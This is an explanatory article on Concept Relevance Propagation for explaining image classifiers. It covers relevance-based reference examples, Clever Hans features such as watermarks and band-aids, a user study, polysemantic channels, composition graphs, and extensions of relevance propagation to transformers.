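The ActMax examples for channel 361 include spider webs and whiskers, so the channel looks like a detector for thin white strokes. Its RelMax examples, however, mostly show written characters. None of the ActMax examples for the six channels suggest watermarks, so someone who looked only at those examples could easily have concluded that the network had found some bright edges on the safe.

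To see how much the prediction depended on the watermark, the team set the 20 most relevant channels in the band to zero, one after another. Confidence in "safe" declined, but the channels were not decisive because other evidence also supported the class. In a similar test on the "swimming trunks" photograph, however, the network's confidence fell quickly when the team zeroed the channels that encode bare skin.

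The team then checked which classes channel 361 is most relevant to and found similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. A person could overlook the thin, pale lettering, but conditional heatmaps confirmed that the channel's relevance came from it. An odd heatmap for one photograph had thus led the team to a Clever Hans feature shared by at least six classes.

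Channel 361 also has high relevance for "puma", where it picks up the whiskers, and for "spiderweb", where it picks up the web. Deleting the channel would remove these legitimate uses along with the watermark, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes. They infer the likely harm of deletion from the heatmaps and report no accuracy figures for "puma" and "spiderweb" without the channel.

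The puma and the web also explain why the two example sets differ. "White strokes" is a fair description of what excites channel 361, but on ImageNet the network mostly uses the channel for written characters, and a person deciding whether to delete it needs to know both.

### How stable the examples are

Ranking images by sum favours features that cover a large area, such as water, while ranking by maximum favours small features, such as bow ties. The user doesn't know a feature's size in advance, and with ActMax the wrong choice can mislead. For one channel of a VGG-16, ActMax by maximum returns mostly the legs of long-haired dogs, while the other three rankings return maritime scenes. For another channel, ActMax by sum returns round shapes and orange things, while the other three return bow ties and neckties.

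Achtibat and colleagues measured how much the image sets chosen by sum and by maximum overlap, using sets of 8 and of 32 images across all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16. The overlap was generally larger for RelMax than for ActMax. In the early layers it was small for both methods, probably because so many image patches contain something as simple as a red stripe that two rankings rarely pick the same ones. The overlap between ActMax and RelMax sets was below 0.3 even when both methods used sums, the setting in which they agreed most.

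These figures show that RelMax is less sensitive to the arbitrary choice between sum and maximum, which is useful, but they don't show that its examples describe the channel better. Part of this stability may come from how relevance is scaled. It is proportional to the output score that the backward pass starts from, so RelMax tends to select images that the network classified with high confidence. The same few images then have an advantage under both the sum and the maximum.

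That preference becomes a problem when the dataset is too uniform. Pictures of birds often share many features, which makes it hard to tell which of them a channel encodes. Adding ordinary ImageNet photographs helped the team identify a "red spot" channel and a "dots" channel in the bird classifier. But the classifier makes less confident predictions for pictures without birds, so these pictures rarely rank near the top. The team therefore divided the relevances in each layer by the sum of their absolute values, which removes the effect of confidence.

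RelMax shows how a network uses a channel on a particular dataset. If a channel responds to something that never matters for any image in that dataset, RelMax may not show it. Achtibat and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both the images that maximize relevance and those that maximize activation, though they warn that the strongest activations may come from untypical inputs. Some channels are still hard to interpret. For a photograph of a koala, four of the top five channels pointed to the face, but the team could not say with confidence what any of those four encoded there.

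Both methods also show only the highest-ranked examples. Borowski and colleagues found that people tended to do better when they also saw weakly activating images. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses both strongly and weakly activating images in its explanations, along with reconstructions made after turning the feature down and up. It tests the resulting description much as Borowski and colleagues tested people, by having a model predict which of two images activates the feature more.

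### The user study

In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP with 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They fine-tuned one VGG-16 network on data in which only the images of 30 randomly chosen classes had a thick black border, so the border became a clue to the class. They fine-tuned a second VGG-16 on data in which every image had the border, so it carried no information about the class.

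All the test images had the border too. Cropping it out lowered the first network's score for the class by 31.2% on average, and by at least 20% for every image used. It changed the second network's score by less than 2%, so every image had a correct answer.

Each method was judged by 25 workers. Each worker saw 14 explanations from a single method, seven for each network, and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. Workers also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations. Besides CRP and LRP, the study covered three common heatmap methods. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late convolutional layer, SHAP replaces groups of pixels and measures the effect, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients between a blank image and the real one.

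| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax examples | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Readers were much more accurate with CRP than with the other methods. They spotted 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered, but wrongly said it mattered in 27.4% of the other cases. The ratings suggest that asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor way to judge it. Readers of Integrated Gradients were the most confident but did little better than chance. CRP was rated lowest for clarity, though its gap to Grad-CAM is within the margin of error. Its explanations contain much more to look at, and Achtibat and colleagues suspect that this overwhelmed some workers.

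The comparison with LRP is the most informative, because CRP splits up the same kind of heatmap. The difference of 24 points must come from what CRP adds, but it adds several things at once. Workers in the CRP group saw the four most relevant channels, each with its own heatmap, a masked copy of the input, masked reference examples and a short text label. MILAN, a program that describes sets of images in words, suggested the labels, and Achtibat and colleagues refined them where they thought it necessary. Only the CRP group had labels, and one that mentioned a frame or a border would have nearly revealed the answer. The study didn't test CRP without labels, so we can't tell how much they helped.

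Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 workers per group so that the differences in accuracy would be significant. If they made that choice after seeing results, the reported p-values (all below 0.0008) are too low. Still, a 17-point lead over Grad-CAM, with standard errors of about 3.4 points in each group, is unlikely to come from that choice alone.

The question also mentioned the border, so the workers only had to check one suspicion, whereas nobody had told the researchers about the watermark on the safe. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the search for unknown faults to future studies. The study supports CRP as a whole over single heatmaps, but no group saw ActMax examples, so it didn't compare choosing examples by relevance with choosing them by activation. The evidence for choosing by relevance comes from the individual channels and the overlap measurements.

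## Channels, concepts and circuits: how CRP relates to mechanistic interpretability

The phrase "white strokes" describes everything that channel 361 picked up, including watermarks, whiskers and spider webs. Some channels pick up things that no single phrase describes, so a label inferred from the reference examples may be wrong for the photograph being explained.

### Does a channel encode one concept?

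Achtibat and colleagues have two grounds for assuming so. The first is that a filter computes the same function at every position, but one function can respond to two unrelated things. The second is that earlier studies had found units with recognisable meanings in networks that weren't trained to have them, including units that respond to a concept in a photograph, in a cartoon and as a written word. A footnote adds that, according to this literature, polysemantic units (which respond to several unrelated things) are rare in networks trained on ImageNet. Elsewhere the paper cites four of the same six works as reports of polysemantic neurons. Both claims can be true, but the paper doesn't count how many units are polysemantic.

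It also concedes that the assumption "will in general not hold", because several filters may together encode similar or compound concepts. For instance, four channels of a VGG-16 respond to animal legs. The team used the reference examples to sort them by fur: 328 for long and bright, 282 for short and bright, 139 for long and dark, and 359 for short and dark. Yet for a brown, long-haired dog, the network relied strongly on 282 and 359, the two "short-haired" channels, so either a label is wrong or the channels divide up the legs in some other way.

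The car-and-coarse-pattern channel (number 350) shows the opposite, several concepts in one channel. Of the ten classes that activate it most on average, eight are vehicles and the other two are bananas and artichokes. The three classes for which it is most relevant are alligator, limousine and crocodile. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that grey colour and texture connect these three, but ranking by relevance has clearly narrowed the mixture without removing it. They also warn that the examples for a polysemantic channel may all show the same meaning.

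Besides the koala, the paper presents two more explanations as hard to interpret. For a lampshade, three of the five leading channels might encode either the texture of the shade or its lower edge. For a grey catbird, two channels clearly encode grey, while a third seems to respond to both grey birds and straight lines, perhaps because many of its example birds have long, straight beaks. The paper lists four possible reasons for such failures: redundant channels, abstract or polysemantic concepts, reference images that are too alike, and vague heatmaps. A reader can't easily tell which of these caused a particular failure.

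The first open challenge the CRP paper lists is that a network may not divide up the world as people do. The paper reports from experience that concepts are more distinct in accurate networks than in inaccurate ones, and in VGG models than in ResNets. Most of the other challenges concern the user's workload. The user has to choose a layer, a propagation rule and a criterion for selecting examples, and each choice can change what the explanation shows.

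### Superposition and ways around it

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it to argue that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition. A layer with 512 channels has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If features seldom occur together, a network can represent each in its own direction, with a little interference between them. Each channel then takes part in many features, and its relevance for a particular photograph could come from any of them.

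One remedy keeps LRP and changes the units. Pattarawat Chormai and colleagues proposed in 2022 to look for relevant subspaces, meaning combinations of channels, instead of single channels. Suppose two channels have activations $\mathbf{a} = (3, 1)$ and feed an output with weights $\mathbf{w} = (1, 1)$. LRP gives them relevances of 3 and 1. The same activations can be described by two other perpendicular directions, $\mathbf{u}_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\mathbf{u}_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The relevance of a direction is then

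$$R_k = (\mathbf{u}_k^{\top}\mathbf{a})(\mathbf{u}_k^{\top}\mathbf{w})$$

which gives 4 for $\mathbf{u}_1$ and 0 for $\mathbf{u}_2$. The total is unchanged, and so is the prediction, but what looked like two contributors is now one that the two channels share. Achtibat and colleagues note that CRP works with groups of filters too. The hard part is choosing the directions, because every rotation conserves the total and most of them mean nothing to a person.

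*PURE* (2024) keeps neurons as the unit of analysis but splits each polysemantic neuron into several, one for each meaning. It assumes that each meaning has its own circuit, a set of lower-level units that activates the neuron when that meaning is present. The method takes the images that activate the neuron most, runs a partial backward pass from the neuron for each image, and records how much each lower-level unit contributed. It then groups the images by these contributions using k-means clustering. In the paper's main example, this divides one neuron into a "hairy dog" neuron and a "maze" neuron. Images that look different can end up in the same group if the same lower-level units activated the neuron.

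A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. A condition set could list these features instead of channels. The explanation would then also depend on the second network, and any relevance that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct would not be assigned to any feature. Common summary scores are also often not enough to show whether a feature reflects something the original network learned.

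### The 2026 case for single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reopened the question of whether any of these repairs are necessary. Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1 and concluded that superposition was the wrong explanation for its tangled neurons. On this reading, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata attributes the apparent chaos in the last layer to flaws in the architecture, and says weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. In versions with later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

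This matters for CRP because VGG-16 and ResNet are image classifiers of the same era. If Cammarata is right, the one-concept assumption is safer than it looked in 2023, at least for well-designed networks. But a channel can have a single function and still be hard to interpret from examples. Someone who sees four cats and four cars will probably conclude that the channel has two meanings, and will not think of a V.

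Most of the other new evidence comes from language models, whose neurons sit in MLP blocks, fully connected layers that alternate with attention layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire, much as RelMax does for channels. One neuron in a Llama model responds to seemingly unrelated inputs about the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and contributes the name "John" to the output in both cases.

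Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A conditional heatmap concerns a single input, so the channel only needs to contribute one concept on that input. Reference examples, however, have to describe the channel across a whole dataset, where it may contribute different concepts in different images. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, allows for this by clustering a neuron's circuits into modes, an idea close to *PURE*.

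The claim has met resistance. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of the inner workings of top models below 0.01%, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their prediction loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron is readable, a person has more to read in a larger model. CRP already has this problem at the scale of VGG-16, where a typical explanation shows only four or five of the dozens of channels that carry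 most of a layer's relevance.

### Composition graphs and circuits

CRP can also explain a channel through the channels below it. Achtibat and colleagues call the result a concept composition graph. To find out how much channel *j* depends on channel *i* in the layer below, they add up the relevance that passes between them over all pairs of positions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{s} \sum_{t} R_{(i,s) \leftarrow (j,t)}$$

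Here *s* runs over the positions in the lower channel and *t* over those in the upper one. Their main example is a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, which VGG-16 classified correctly. The graph starts from channel 102 in the last convolutional layer, which the team named "animal on branch":

1. A backward pass with channel 102 as the condition gives the relevance of every channel in the layer below. The two highest become the first branches of the graph.
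2. For each of these two, another backward pass adds that channel to the condition set and continues down one more layer, where the ranking begins again.

The separate passes are necessary because relevance from different channels mixes once it reaches a shared layer. A single pass would also reach the third layer, but it would not show how much relevance came through each branch. Following two branches per channel through two lower layers takes three passes. With *k* branches, each further layer multiplies the number of new passes by *k*, so computing a complete graph of a deep network is infeasible.

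In the bee-eater graph, "animal on branch" divides into channels for the branch, such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", and for the plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". A similar graph for a leopard traces "animal in dry grassland" partly to vegetation and partly to a dotted texture. Both graphs suggest that some high-level channels encode an animal together with its usual surroundings, which might not be obvious from their reference examples alone.

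These graphs resemble the circuits of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the computations inside a trained network part by part. Cammarata, Olah and colleagues started this line of work for image classifiers in 2020 with the Circuits articles in the online journal Distill, reading connections directly from the weights. Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs trace how a language model produced its answer to one prompt, using features from a replacement model that imitates the MLP blocks.

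| | Composition graphs | Distill circuits | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Channels | Channels | Learned features of a replacement model |
| Connections | Relevance passed down | Weights | Contribution of one feature to another |
| Scope | One input | All inputs | One prompt |
| Interventions | None reported for the graphs | In some cases, such as curve detectors rebuilt with hand-set weights | Features suppressed or boosted in the original model |

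A weight shows how one channel can affect another on any image, while relevance shows how much it contributed on a particular image. A graph built from relevance therefore leaves out everything that did not matter for that image. It may also leave out inhibition, because the z⁺ rule passes no relevance to inputs that reduced a channel's activation. Distill circuits often depend on such negative connections, for example when a curve detector suppresses curves of the opposite orientation.

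In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from full decomposition, towards work that can help AI safety within about 18 months. Part of that work is finding out what a model was "thinking" when it did something unwanted. Like CRP, this kind of work tries to explain what a model did in a single case.

### Pasting a band-aid into the activations

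Achtibat and colleagues carried out an intervention, though not to check their graphs. They trained a VGG-16 to diagnose skin lesions on ISIC 2019, a collection of photographs, many of which contain a colourful band-aid. The network classified 82.15% of the test images correctly. For one picture with a band-aid, CRP ranked channel 248 ("colorful band-aid") first in the last convolutional layer and channel 12 ("yellow") first in the earliest one.

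To test whether the band-aid affected diagnoses, the team inserted it into 160 pictures that had none, working on the activations instead of the pixels:

$$\mathbf{Z}_m(\alpha) = \mathbf{Z}_m + \alpha\,\mathbf{M}_p \circ (\mathbf{Z}_p - \mathbf{Z}_m)$$

$\mathbf{Z}_m$ holds a layer's activations for the picture without a band-aid, and $\mathbf{Z}_p$ holds those for a picture with one. The mask $\mathbf{M}_p$ is 1 where the band-aid is and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies position by position. As α goes from 0 to 1, the band-aid's activations gradually replace the original ones there.

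On average, the score for melanocytic nevus, a benign mole, rose the most, and the score for class 0 fell the most. Class 0 is melanoma if the numbering follows the paper's list of diagnoses. The diagnosis changed in some pictures. The team then did the reverse in 25 pictures with band-aids, replacing the band-aid's activations with average activations from a picture of bare skin, and the nevus score fell.

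Relevance scores had shown that the band-aid channels contributed to a particular prediction. The experiment also showed that a band-aid shifts the diagnosis of other patients' pictures, and in which direction. This is stronger evidence of a Clever Hans feature than any heatmap, and the two directions agree. The relevance of channel 248 also rose with the insertion and fell with the removal, but this is weaker evidence because the team had just changed that channel's activations.

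The intervention tests the effect of band-aids more precisely than the effect of channel 248, which it doesn't isolate because it overwrites all 512 channels inside the mask. The team also didn't paste in a harmless patch of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect came from covering part of the picture.

### Relevance in transformers

Language models and many newer image models are transformers, and the basic LRP rule doesn't fit them. The rule assumes that every contribution is an activation times a fixed weight, but an attention layer computes its weights from the input and multiplies them by values that also come from the input. If the two factors are 3 and 2, their product is 6, and setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so the multiplication doesn't determine how to divide the 6 between them.

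Researchers began with partial solutions. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to score attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and stopped the backward pass at the layer of interest. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLP blocks. AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues presented in 2024, covers both kinds of block. It gives each factor of a product half of the relevance, so both would get 3 in the example. It also has rules for normalization layers and for the softmax function, which turns raw scores into attention weights. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses AttnLRP on forecasting models, writes it as the input times a modified gradient, so it needs only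 one backward pass.

The half-and-half rule can divide relevance differently for the same function, depending on the order in which the network multiplies its factors. Take the product *abc*. If the network computes *ab* first and then multiplies by *c*, the rule gives *c* half of the relevance and *a* and *b* a quarter each. If it computes *bc* first, *a* gets half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises this objection to AttnLRP and compares LRP with leave-one-out, which removes one part of the input at a time and measures how the output changes. The two agreed better when relevance bypassed the softmax and flowed only through the values. But bypassing the softmax leaves the explanation incomplete, because it doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

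Other work fills gaps in the rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers must also assign relevance to token positions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the elementary operations recorded during the forward pass, so users don't need a new implementation for each architecture. Achtibat and colleagues had named the lack of a complete LRP library as one of CRP's practical obstacles.

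With suitable rules, relevance can also help to find circuits. The usual test in language models is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures the effect, much like the band-aid experiment. Doing this for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, a shortcut called attribution patching. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with LRP coefficients. It tested this on eight models, from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to a Qwen2 model with 7 billion, using 100 prompts in which the model has to work out who received something. The relevance-based estimates matched real patching more closely than the gradient-based ones, especially for the outputs of MLP blocks and for the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output. This is more direct evidence that relevance measures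 what units do than the CRP paper's channel-removal curves, because it compares both relevance and a rival method with an actual intervention.

The remaining bottleneck is that a person has to look at the reference examples. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), from the group behind CRP, instead uses a foundation model trained on several kinds of data to turn each neuron's examples into a vector that represents their meaning. Users can then search a network for a concept, or compare what two networks have learned, without inspecting the neurons one by one. The search still relies on the assumption that each channel represents one concept, so if a channel's examples show alligators and limousines, a single vector has to represent both.
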